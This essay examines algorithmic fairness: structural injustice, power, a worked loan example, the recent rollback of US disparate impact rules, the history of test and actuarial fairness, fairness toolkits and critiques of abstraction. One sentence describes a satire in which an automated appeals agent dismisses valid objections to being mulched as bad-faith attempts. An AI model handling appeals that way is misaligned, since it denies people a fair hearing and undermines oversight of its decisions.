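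No single document could prove a claim like this. The evidence would include where planners put highways, what they allowed people to build, how rents compare with wages, and whether people in Sandy's position regularly end up in the same trouble. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, aim to make such evidence measurable. They define a social determinant as a condition of a place, institution or policy that social forces have substantially shaped, such as school funding per pupil. A government can improve the schools or the air within a postcode, but the postcode itself does not qualify because it is only an administrative label.

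A diagnostic that compares racial groups could easily miss Sandy, who is white, because it would count her in the group that usually fares better. If she applied to the lender for the deposit, the model might correctly predict that someone with her rent and car payments would struggle to repay, and refuse her. The refusal would probably be lawful, but it would still bring her closer to homelessness.

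Young distinguishes what she calls political responsibility from legal liability. Liability is assigned to whoever caused a past harm, and finding one party guilty usually clears the others. It also treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. Political responsibility applies when the normal state is itself unjust, and its aim is to change the process that made it so. Everyone whose actions contribute to that process shares the responsibility and has considerable freedom in how to carry it out. Even victims have some of it, and Young thinks they should often take the lead because they understand the likely effects of a proposed remedy. She reserves blame for specific wrongs, and thinks a bank deserves punishment for redlining, or refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods.

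Young's idea seems to make nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replies that people should give priority to graver injustices, and that each person should consider their connection to the process, their power to change it, how much they benefit from it and their interest in changing it. A mortgage lender would therefore have to do more than an ordinary tenant. These considerations help people set priorities, but they don't establish when a lender has done enough, so the idea is hard for a court or regulator to enforce.

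### Power over the system

In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri told readers to ask how AI shifts power rather than whether it is good or fair. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, apply a similar view to the data from which models learn. They begin with Facebook's "real name" policy, under which the platform cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North American users in 2015 because its algorithm failed to recognise their names as real. An engineer might conclude that the training data contained too few Indigenous names and add more. Miceli and colleagues call this diagnosis correct but insufficient, because it leaves out who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

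Miceli and colleagues make a similar argument about facial analysis. In a test of three commercial gender classifiers, the software was up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. More varied photographs could narrow that gap, but someone has to collect them and pay workers to label them, often at low piece rates and under close surveillance. A more accurate system may also make it easier for police to watch communities that already have good reason to fear them. Evidence of unequal power therefore comes from contracts, working conditions, ownership and records of who approved a project. Miceli and colleagues call research that examines the powerful in this way "studying up", a phrase they borrow from the anthropologist Laura Nader.

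The power view explains why a technically improved system can still be objectionable. But it needs a further standard to separate legitimate authority from domination, since every working institution gives some people power over others. It also does little to help a creditworthy applicant whom the model wrongly refused. She would benefit from a more accurate model whoever owned it, and a lender run by its own borrowers could make the same mistake about her. Miceli and colleagues accept that reducing measured bias sometimes reduces harm, but they object that this work can draw attention away from the question of whether anyone should build the system.

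### One loan table with two histories

The same loan table can arise from different histories. Suppose first that groups A and B are ethnic groups in a city where banks redlined B's neighbourhoods for decades. B's families could not buy homes, and their children inherited little. When applicants from B lose a month's wages today, they have no savings and no relatives who can help, so more of them default.

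Suppose instead that group A consists of people in their forties and group B of people in their early twenties. Age is also a protected characteristic under US credit law. The younger applicants have had less time to save, and they change jobs more often. Nobody excluded them, and most will eventually join group A.

In both cases the base rates are 60% and 40%, and a toolkit would print the same report, including the approval ratio and the repayment rates. An investigator could only tell the histories apart by checking old lending maps and property records, or by following the young borrowers for twenty years to see whether they came to repay as older borrowers do.

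On Young's account, the first history is a structural injustice, and the lender's refusals help continue it, because people who can't borrow find it harder to build the savings that would make them safe borrowers. The second history probably contains no injustice. Unequal power looks much the same in both, since the lender sets the terms and applicants can only accept them or go elsewhere.

The lender cannot work out from the history which threshold to use. If it lowered the threshold for group B, it would approve people the model rates as riskier than anyone it approves now, and many would default and damage their credit records. Help with savings, or a public guarantee for the loans, might do more for them. History matters more for deciding whether anyone owes group B a remedy, and who should pay for it.

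### A fair system for mulching people

A system can also be wrong without treating any group worse than another. In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) describe a fictional algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into nutritious slurry, to ease food shortages and the burden of an ageing population. In the style of a serious technical paper, they then audit the system and improve its fairness, accountability and transparency. After the audit, the selection rate for every demographic group lies between 41% and 57%. The lowest rate is 0.72 times the highest, which would still miss the four-fifths threshold, but further tuning could bring every group to exactly 50%.

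Demographic parity compares how people fare relative to each other, but the wrong here is what the system does to each of them. The audit compares elderly people only with one another. Comparing them with younger people would show that the algorithm selects by age, but the developers could pass that test by mulching people of all ages at the same rate, which would be worse.

The satire embarrasses organisations that treat a passed audit as permission, but it does not refute fairness measures, whose developers rarely present them as a complete test of whether a system is acceptable. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), similarly satirises the tests that companies use to certify language models as safe. Its "MulchBench" contains 4,000 mulching scenarios and is described as "widely used", although it does not measure moral correctness. The sequel also describes an appeals process in which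 an automated agent classifies valid concerns as rare and bad-faith attempts to avoid mulching as frequent.

### A gap that most people accept

By contrast, breast cancer screening fails demographic parity badly. Suppose a model recommends a mammogram to 900 of 1,000 women in their fifties and to 2 of 1,000 men, an approval ratio of about 0.002. Few people would call this bias, because men rarely get breast cancer and inviting more of them would expose them to tests they don't need. Screening women also doesn't deprive men of anything they have a claim to.

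A gap between men and women can be acceptable even when a gap among women is not. Some women live near a clinic, while others depend on an infrequent bus or work for employers who give no time off. Tang and colleagues, whose applications include breast cancer screening in a US health system, argue that people with the same protected attributes can face very different obstacles depending on where they live. A report that compared only men and women would draw attention to the acceptable gap and hide the unacceptable one by averaging across all women.

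### Ignoring group membership or correcting disadvantage

People who agree about all these facts can still disagree about what fairness requires. One view, often called anti-classification, is that fairness forbids treating people differently because of their group. The rival view, anti-subordination, is that fairness requires action against practices that keep a group disadvantaged, even if that means taking group membership into account. The two views conflict when a toolkit equalises approval rates by giving men and women separate thresholds. Supporters of anti-subordination may see this as a remedy, while supporters of anti-classification will see it as direct discrimination.

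Since 2025 the US government has moved sharply towards anti-classification. Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed disparate impact from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Those rules had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the change as proposed, and the new rules took effect on 21 July 2026.

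Other agencies have followed. The Education Department announced in July 2026 that it would treat unequal effects as discrimination only if someone intended them. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, connects this change to a long dispute over why schools suspend and expel Black students more often. The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate impact enforcement in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old disparate impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

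The fullest legal argument for the change came in June 2026 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which called the EEOC guidelines unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office reasoned that employers who fear liability for unequal results will protect themselves by considering race in hiring, so the guidelines work as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The office would allow disparate-impact claims only against practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful, and workers would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity.

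The loan example makes the worry about incentives plausible. Eight more approvals in group B would raise the ratio to 0.8, and a nervous lender could find them by reviewing only that group's refused applications. Still, the older three-step test did not impose a quota. An employer with unequal results could win by showing that its policy served a legitimate purpose, unless the worker then showed that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

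Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends that test in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that it rightly examines whether any screening tool measures what the job requires. AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. This seems to undercut a standard based on intent. A model can learn a proxy for race that nobody asked for, and then a claimant has no discriminatory intent to prove.

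The Justice Department's demand for proof of causation would also let lenders defend themselves with the history that makes the gap a structural injustice. If courts applied the demand to lending, the redlined applicants of group B would have to show that the lender's model caused the gap, and the lender could answer that decades of exclusion had caused it.

Courts have not settled the matter. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit seeking to overturn the credit rule. Rouzer (2026) summarises their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* and notes that, as of 2023, lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score and income. Greenberg Traurig (2026), in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows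 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act.

Some states are moving in the other direction. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The lenders argue that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. For now, an approval ratio of 0.786 could help start a case under New Jersey's rule but not under the federal credit rule.

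### Partisan slant as a separate quantity

A second order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, followed on 23 July 2025. It directed federal agencies to buy language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if the models are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order applies only to federal purchases.

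The order's main argument is that officials need accurate answers, and it cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the American founders. Critics reply that the government is using its buying power to decide which ideas count as ideology. The order objects to developers building concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism into models. Systemic racism is close to what Young calls structural injustice, so an answer that one side considers an accurate account of bias may seem slanted to the other.

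OpenAI and Anthropic both measure political slant by comparing a chatbot's answers. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions and with different degrees of emotion. A grading model checks each answer for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. Anthropic's test, published the following month, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model checks whether the chatbot is equally thorough and willing to help in both answers.

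These scores depend on a grader's judgement of what equal treatment looks like, not on a confusion matrix. They compare political positions, which have no base rate of repayment or rearrest. Treating two positions equally can also conflict with accuracy if the evidence strongly favours one of them. A chatbot could score perfectly on both tests and still give women worse loan advice than men, because neither test is designed to compare advice by gender.

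## Why fairness tools are built on mathematical definitions

Lenders may worry about many legal and political meanings of bias, but free software covers only one of them, the measured gap between groups. The best-known toolkits compute rates from a table, though they could have asked who chose a model's purpose or taken the user through the history of a neighbourhood. There are several competing explanations for why they were built this way. Older fields had already turned fairness into formulas, and software can only process certain kinds of data. Researchers' careers, the interests of the companies that pay for the tools, and compliance departments' need for a figure to put on file may also have played a part.

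These explanations are compatible, but they predict different things. If the formulas came from older fields, they should predate machine learning. If the data format were the main cause, other kinds of fairness software should be hard for anyone to write. If company interests were the main cause, university tools should be less mathematical than company tools.

### Test fairness and the four-fifths rule

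Quantitative definitions of fairness predate machine learning. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace them through half a century of educational and employment testing and find that some early definitions are similar or identical to current ones.

After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, critics argued that tests used to select applicants unfairly kept out Black people, and psychologists tried to define test unfairness precisely. In 1968 Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions for a group were consistently too high or too low, a criterion close to calibration. In 1971 Robert Thorndike compared the number of people a test selects from each group with the number in that group who would succeed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that, among people who would succeed, each group should be selected at the same rate, which is now called equal opportunity.

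The loan model passes Cole's test. By Thorndike's measure, it favours group B, which gets 440 approvals for 400 people who would repay (a ratio of 1.10), while group A gets 560 approvals for 600 (0.93). By demographic parity, it favours group A, because it approves a larger share of that group. Psychologists were already dealing with conflicting measures four decades before the dispute over COMPAS.

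Despite the resemblance, computer scientists may not have copied the older work. Hutchinson and Mitchell also find that later researchers largely overlooked other insights from the testing debate, which suggests that they rediscovered some measures independently. This would not be surprising, because a four-way table yields only a few ratios.

The four-fifths rule, by contrast, was built directly into software. In 1978 four US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how employers can show that a hiring procedure with unequal effects is related to the job. Regulators who follow the guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of 27 AI ethics toolkits, Wong, Madaio and Merrill note that one of them, Audit-AI, explicitly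 cites the guidelines. Its cut-off for statistical significance also follows the practice of the EEOC, the US employment regulator.

A significance test matters because the ratio does not depend on how many people it covers. If a small lender had 25 applicants from each group and approved 14 and 11 of them, the ratio would be 0.786, the same as in the loan example. One more approval in group B would raise it to 0.857, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The ratio is also easy to pass when most people succeed. Approval rates of 98% and 79% pass at 0.81, although the second group's refusal rate is more than ten times the first's. Hiring rates of 2% and 1% fail, even though the gap is one percentage point.

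Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to ask an employer for a justification, but a dashboard that colours 0.81 green and 0.79 red presents it as a verdict. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that its withdrawal of the guidelines would be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply them. Toolkits could keep 0.8 as a default even if the threshold loses its original legal purpose.

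### The insurers' idea of fairness

Insurers used a different mathematical idea of fairness, and set a precedent for companies using such ideas to protect themselves. In *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, Ochigame (2020) describes how US life insurers began to set different rates by race in 1881 and defended them with average death rates. Three years later Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a ban. Opponents cited the death statistics, while Chappelle and his allies pointed to African Americans' future prospects and potential for equality. The bill passed, and several other states followed.

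In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist activists again attacked the way insurers sorted customers by risk. The industry replied with "actuarial fairness", the principle that each person should pay for their own risk. Suppose the lender insured its approved loans against default and charged each group for its own defaults. Group B's borrowers default nearly twice as often as group A's, so they would pay nearly twice as much, which is fair by this principle. Someone who sees insurance as solidarity would charge everyone the same. Among today's measures, calibration resembles actuarial fairness because it ties a person's treatment to an accurate estimate of risk, while demographic parity is closer to the solidarity view because it requires equal results whatever the risk.

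The insurance industry promoted actuarial fairness in advertisements and presented the subject as too technical for activists. By the early 1980s, Ochigame writes, it had effectively defeated their efforts to pass a federal law requiring unisex insurance. Fair, Isaac & Company, which sold credit scorecards, appealed similarly to statistical objectivity. It wanted to avoid a proposed law that would have banned scorecards, and to make statistical scoring the accepted way of showing that a lender was fair.

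Today's toolkits use only part of the actuarial approach. Insurers in the 1970s equated fairness with accurate prediction, whereas most researchers now treat fairness and accuracy as separate goals that can conflict. For example, a lender may have to give up some profit to equalise error rates between groups, which actuarial fairness never required.

### What the software can take in

Any fairness measure has to run on data that someone holds. Fairlearn needs three columns, which don't include the history of a housing market.

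*Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field, defines a "fairness bug" as an imperfection in software that causes a mismatch between desired fairness conditions and actual outcomes. Testers look for these bugs by running the code. To recognise one, they need an "oracle", a rule that tells correct results from incorrect ones. An ordinary oracle can check a single output, such as whether a calculator returns 4 for 2 + 2. A single refusal can't reveal a failure of demographic parity, so a fairness oracle for it has to compare many decisions. Different definitions of fairness can require different oracles. If a lender's software works as intended in an unjust housing market, running the code will not reveal the injustice.

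A toolkit's limits can change which problem people choose to solve. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) recruited practitioners who had met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. The researchers gave them about 650 records of Portuguese secondary school students and asked them to build a model to help teachers allocate tutoring. Eleven people finished the task and then tried Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 while thinking aloud. Seven had planned to predict a quantity, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category once they saw that the toolkits supported this better. Only two participants objected to letting a toolkit influence the kind of problem they solved.

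Missing group data can also limit a toolkit. A participant in Sweden told Deng and colleagues that datasets there do not commonly record race. US employers record race and sex partly because the EEOC requires annual EEO-1 workforce reports. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the commission voted 2–1 in 2026 to propose ending that requirement. If employers then stopped recording race and sex, a toolkit could not compare those groups.

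The data format explains why a program that compares groups does so with rates, but not why organisations so often turn to such a program first, since other kinds of fairness tools exist. Deon, one of the 27 toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, is a small program that generates an ethics checklist for data scientists. Another, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, gives community groups questions to ask policymakers and vendors. Only 11 of the 27 included open-source code, and others took the form of worksheets, group exercises or cards. Even a formula can use more than labels and groups if someone collects the data, as Tang and colleagues propose to do for conditions such as school funding.

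### What researchers gain from general methods

General methods may be better for an academic career. A formula that works on any four-way table applies to loans, bail and hiring, whereas a study of redlining in one city is mostly useful to people concerned with that city. Researchers can also show that a new method beats an old one on a shared dataset, which gives reviewers a result they can check quickly. Most of the articles that Putman and colleagues surveyed compared algorithms in this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes problems and discrepancies in the model itself as the most commonly studied form of algorithmic bias.

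Citation counts give this explanation some support. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, July 2026) sorted 692 publications on AI bias into five areas. The largest, with 319 papers, was general fairness and bias mitigation, which covers methods not tied to one field. The median paper there had 13 citations, compared with 6 for language models and 3 for recommender systems. The median for health research was 10, which is not clearly lower.

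The most-cited works, however, were mostly not new formulas. The top paper, by Obermeyer and colleagues, examined racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' health and had 5,913 citations. A critique of large language models by Bender and colleagues had 5,297, and a formal definition of fairness by Dwork and colleagues came third with 3,331. Researchers can apparently also win recognition by investigating a deployed system or criticising a whole technology. But citation counts cover only published work, so we can't tell from them how many such projects never found funding or a willing reviewer.

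Judging by public code, researchers and students are also a large part of the audience for toolkits. In March 2025, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that import any of seven toolkits (*Fairness Set and Forgotten*). Of the 1,096 candidates they found, 25.1% were code for replicating research papers and 23.6% were teaching or other academic material. Only 31 appeared to apply machine learning to a practical problem, and 20 remained after they removed copies and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation.

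Even the 20 may overstate practical use. Nineteen had two or fewer "stars", which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. All recorded changes to ten of them fall between September and December 2024, about the length of a university term, and two have what looks like a course code in their names. The search covered only public code, so it provides little evidence of how often banks or hospitals use the same toolkits.

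### A field concentrated in the United States

Researchers in the United States have an unusually large influence on general fairness methods. Shrestha and colleagues report that US researchers were first authors of 58.3% of the papers in that area (186 of 319), compared with 48.7% of the whole collection. The corresponding figure for all authors is 55.4%, which must have a different denominator, since every paper with a US first author has at least one US author.

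The figures for institutions are easier to misread. Among the 20 leading institutions in a chart, Google has an 18.6% share in general fairness, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University with 11.1%. These percentages exclude the rest of the 703 institutions in the collection and count every author separately, so a paper with six Google authors counts six times. They do not show that Google wrote nearly a fifth of all general fairness research. Among first authors, again within a leading 20, Google's share falls to 9.6%, behind Carnegie Mellon at 15.8% and Cornell at 10.5%.

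Shrestha and colleagues relied mainly on English-language databases that cover richer countries better, so they probably missed some research from elsewhere. They think broader coverage might change the size of the imbalance but is unlikely to reverse it.

This concentration could help explain why a threshold from US employment practice appears in software used worldwide. It does not explain well why the tools use mathematical definitions, since Young and Hellman also worked in the United States and thought about fairness in very different ways.

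### Companies and problems they can fix in code

Technology companies produced 16 of the 27 toolkits studied in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, university groups produced six, and non-profit organisations produced six. Some toolkits had more than one source. Wong, Madaio and Merrill chose the 27 from 57 candidates, looking for variety and some sign of use, so these counts are not estimates for toolkits in general.

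Critics suspect that companies prefer problems they can fix in code. A company can make a face recognition system more accurate and keep selling it, but it may lose the police as a customer if people object to police using such systems at all. Ochigame argues that researchers, sometimes funded by Silicon Valley firms, tend to reduce discrimination to a trade-off between performance and other mathematical criteria. This leaves out political fights over whether to restrict such technologies by law.

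*Seeing Like a Toolkit* offers some evidence for this view. Many of the 27 toolkits describe fairness as a social as well as a technical problem and recommend talking to affected people, but few explain how to find those people or what power to give them. Most of the practical help is for technical work by individual developers, as if a data scientist who found a serious problem could change the product alone. Only one toolkit, Design Ethically, has resources for workers who want to organise and gain that influence.

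However, formal measures can embarrass companies, as they did when ProPublica published error rates for Northpointe's software. Companies also do not consistently express more confidence in mathematics than universities do. According to its documentation, the Bias Report from the University of Chicago's Aequitas rates a model as fair if it passes every fairness metric. IBM, by contrast, warns that the metrics in AI Fairness 360 do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations, and Google tells users of its What-If Tool that no single definition of fairness is right. Microsoft has also published Community Jury, a method for discussing a technology with the people it affects, which needs no fairness formula.

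Developers also don't seem especially keen to fix bias in code. In the 20 GitHub projects, 99 of the 106 calls to fairness functions measured or displayed bias, and only seven tried to reduce it. This is weak evidence about companies, because many of the projects look like coursework. But companies might also hesitate to use methods that change a model's decisions after it has made them. A practitioner interviewed for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) suggested that the public might react badly if a company admitted to doing this.

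Company interests therefore better explain why these tools are free and widely available than why they use the formulas they do. These replies may not rule out a more cautious version of the criticism, which is that a company might prefer an occasional embarrassing number to a ban, and so benefit even from tools that make it look bad. That may be true, but it is hard to test because it fits flattering and unflattering tools equally well.

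### A number for the compliance file

People outside the engineering team often decide whether a fairness assessment happens at all. In an anonymous survey that Deng and colleagues ran after their interviews, 22 of the 24 people who answered the question said demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. When asked which experts they would involve in a fairness issue, 21 of 27 chose legal and regulatory experts. One respondent wanted toolkits to produce scorecards for customers and investors. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, so a standard report may be attractive because there is nothing else to follow. However, these are small numbers from volunteers, and only 21 of the 71 people who started the survey finished it.

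Lee and Singh compared six open-source toolkits with the needs practitioners described in interviews and a survey. According to Deng and colleagues, Lee and Singh found that practitioners wanted toolkits that fitted easily into their existing work, and that users struggled to find the resources they most needed. Ten of the eleven people Deng and colleagues later observed also considered easy integration essential, and several liked Fairlearn's charts because they could show them to managers. Ratios and charts suit these requirements well because developers can add them to routine tests and managers can read them in a minute.

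When a fairness assessment is easy to add, people can add it without thinking about it. Most of the participants in that study copied code from the toolkit's examples, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of measure or sensitive attribute would imply. Nine had identified sex as a sensitive attribute. Most of them tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such attributes, and none of those who did so considered whether other columns might reveal the same information.

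Balayn and colleagues looked for this "checkbox" attitude in interviews with 30 practitioners, who talked through two healthcare tasks. The first was to predict which patients would return to hospital, and the second was to predict how heavily people would use medical services. The researchers had planted problems in the data. In the second task, for example, they had deleted the body weights of some people, mostly women, so anyone who dropped incomplete rows would have removed many women's records.

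Eleven of the 30 said they would use all the available fairness metrics. When base rates differ, no realistic model can pass them all, so the practitioner still has to decide which failures matter. Nine, including two of those eleven, would have consulted experts or the law. Five warned that metrics could become checkboxes, and one of them described how easily a team could think "we checked the fairness box because we implemented this specific library".

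However, compliance does not have to produce a number. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes how academics in the UK and an Italian technology company built a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The tool, a web application mainly for product managers, lists the tasks the law requires and produces a document recording the work. The academics also wanted it to cover areas where they considered the law weak or vague, such as complaints from people affected by a system. The company's staff knew from experience that compliance experts write checklists in language that other departments can't interpret.

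Compliance departments need a record, and a number is the obvious one when the regulator also uses a number. The EEOC has used one since 1978, and New York City requires employers to publish selection ratios for automated hiring tools.

### What the evidence can separate

Psychologists were using several of the group measures by the early 1970s, which rules out the stronger claims that technology companies or machine learning conferences invented them. The tutoring experiment showed that the format of a toolkit changed what people measured while they worked, at least in a small group.

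Research incentives, company interests and compliance are hard to separate because they often influence the same people. A researcher at a technology company may want citations, work for an employer that sells software to banks, and know that the banks' lawyers will ask for a ratio. All three pressures favour a general method with a numerical result. Counting how many authors or toolkits come from companies cannot show which pressure mattered most. A better test would compare tools with the same purpose but different funders.

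A change in the law could also help show why toolkits use the 0.8 threshold. If the EEOC abandons the 1978 guidelines and toolkits drop the threshold soon afterwards, regulation was probably keeping it in place. If the threshold survives for years, habit or demand from elsewhere would be a better explanation. Either outcome would be weak evidence about why toolkits calculate ratios at all.

### What mathematical form makes possible

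Developers also have good practical reason to use formulas, because other people can check and compare the results. Anyone who has the loan table and the definition of demographic parity will get a ratio of 0.786, whether they work for the lender, a regulator or a newspaper. If the lender changes its model, they can repeat the calculation to see whether the gap has narrowed. They can also apply the same measure to decisions made by the lender's staff, much as Saleiro and colleagues compared a model with a city's existing way of choosing people to help.

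Precise claims are also easier to prove wrong. ProPublica published its data and method, so another researcher could find the error in its overall rearrest rate and work out which conclusions it affected. The broader charge that COMPAS belongs to an unjust criminal justice system may be more important, but nobody could check it by reanalyzing the data. Without exact definitions, neither Chouldechova nor Kleinberg and colleagues could have proved that some reasonable-sounding demands are incompatible.

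In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, whom Ochigame quotes, imagined a formal language in which people could settle disputes by calculating. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute made calculations, but they still disagreed about whether to judge the tool from the court's side or the defendant's. Similarly, the Massachusetts legislators of 1884 could accept the insurers' death rates and still decide that an insurer should not charge people more because of their race.

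## Does AI ethics research neglect social structure?

The Massachusetts legislators looked beyond the insurers' death rates to the prospects of Black Americans in a more equal society. Critics say that research on AI ethics rarely does anything similar. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the harm that people suffer from AI systems comes from institutions and their history.
2. Most fairness research studies only the model, the data that go into it and the decisions that come out.
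3. This research therefore misdescribes much of the harm.
4. A favourable result about a model can also make the institution behind it look legitimate, and so harder to change.

Nobody in this debate disputes that institutions cause harm. People disagree about how much research ignores institutions, whether studying the model makes matters worse, and what a fairness researcher could do instead.

### Five abstraction traps

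Computer scientists routinely describe a program by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it, which they call abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five "traps" and argue that abstraction fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or a labour market, not of a tool inside it.

Researchers fall into the framing trap when they model too little of the system. In most US jurisdictions, for example, a pretrial risk score is only a recommendation that the judge may ignore, so a guarantee about the scores may not hold for the people the judge detains. The lender could have the same problem. Its model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group. If loan officers overruled a quarter of the model's approvals in group B at random, and none in group A, only 60% of creditworthy applicants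 in group B would get a loan, even though the model would still pass an equal opportunity test on its own.

The portability trap means moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. Programmers value reusable code, and the same kind of classifier can predict loan defaults, rearrests or bad hires. Selbst and colleagues compare this to French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

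The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, but may lawfully fire her for other reasons. She loses her job either way, so measuring outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. People also use politics and protest to change what counts as discrimination, while code locks in one definition.

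The ripple effect trap means overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Judges have at least seven accepted reasons to punish, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score estimates only the danger of releasing someone, and a judge who sees scores every day may start to give that danger more weight as a reason to punish.

Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the best response to a problem involves technology. A court might buy software to predict who will miss a hearing, when people miss hearings mainly because they are poor and paying their bus fares might do more good.

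Selbst and colleagues had worked on fair machine learning themselves, and they consider most individual contributions to it excellent on their own terms. They don't want researchers to give up mathematics, but suggest that whatever a researcher models should include at least one social element, such as an institution or a human decision. For the lender, this could mean auditing the loan officers' final decisions as well as the model's, using the same formulas and one more column of data. Solutionism is harder to correct this way, because an organisation has usually decided to build a tool before anyone measures its fairness.

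### Habits borrowed from discrimination law

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that fairness research has inherited three weaknesses from the way US courts think about discrimination.

In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman complained that courts required victims to trace their harm to a particular blameworthy person, which put wider social conditions beyond the law's reach. Hoffmann thinks that researchers who search for "bad data" or "bad algorithms" also neglect those conditions, even though they blame technology rather than a person.

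Courts also consider one characteristic at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that Black women lost employment cases partly because judges compared them with Black men when the issue was race and with white women when it was sex. Software can now check every combination of race and sex. Hoffmann regards this as an improvement, but such checks still take the categories as given and do not explain how society came to rank them.

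The third weakness is a focus on rights, opportunities and money that leaves out injuries to dignity, such as the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly urged researchers in 2022 to look beyond how systems distribute benefits and investigate structural injustice.

Hoffmann's most practical objection is that, even when error rates are equal, a rich applicant has more time and money than a poor one to contest a wrong decision. The four-way table doesn't show this harm, but a lender could measure it by counting how many wrongly refused applicants in each group later get the decision reversed.

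The comparison with law fits disparate-impact cases less well, because claimants in those cases need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. But they must still identify a specific policy that caused the gap, which Sandy, the shop assistant in Young's example, could not have done. Hoffmann limits the argument to US debates and describes these weaknesses as a starting point for better work rather than as fatal.

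### What 526 conference papers show

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, tried to measure how far the field neglects the people whom AI harms. They took every paper from 2018 to 2021 at two leading conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), and analysed 526 of the 535. The coders read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion. They recorded three things:

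- Whether the paper was "concrete", meaning that it dealt with an existing technology or particular people, or "abstract", such as a thought experiment or a purely mathematical treatment.
- How far it dealt with unequal impact. This could be its main subject ("strong"), a substantial part ("medium"), a passing mention ("weak") or absent ("agnostic"). A fifth label, "inadequate", covered papers that were naive about harm or might add to it.
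- Whether a paper that mentioned unequal impact also named the groups affected.

| | 2018 | 2021 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 97 | 180 | 526 |
| Concrete | 41% | 59% | 52% |
| No mention of unequal impact | 61% | 29% | 40% |
| Medium or strong engagement | 12% | 37% | 26% |

Another 31% of all papers mentioned unequal impact only in passing. Of the papers that named groups, 102 mentioned race and 89 mentioned gender, but only 6 mentioned class and 5 mentioned disability.

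The overall improvement mostly reflects AIES moving closer to FAccT. The share of AIES papers that did not mention unequal impact fell from 70% to 34%, while at FAccT it rose from 13% (2 of 16 papers) in 2018 to 22% (18 of 81) in 2021.

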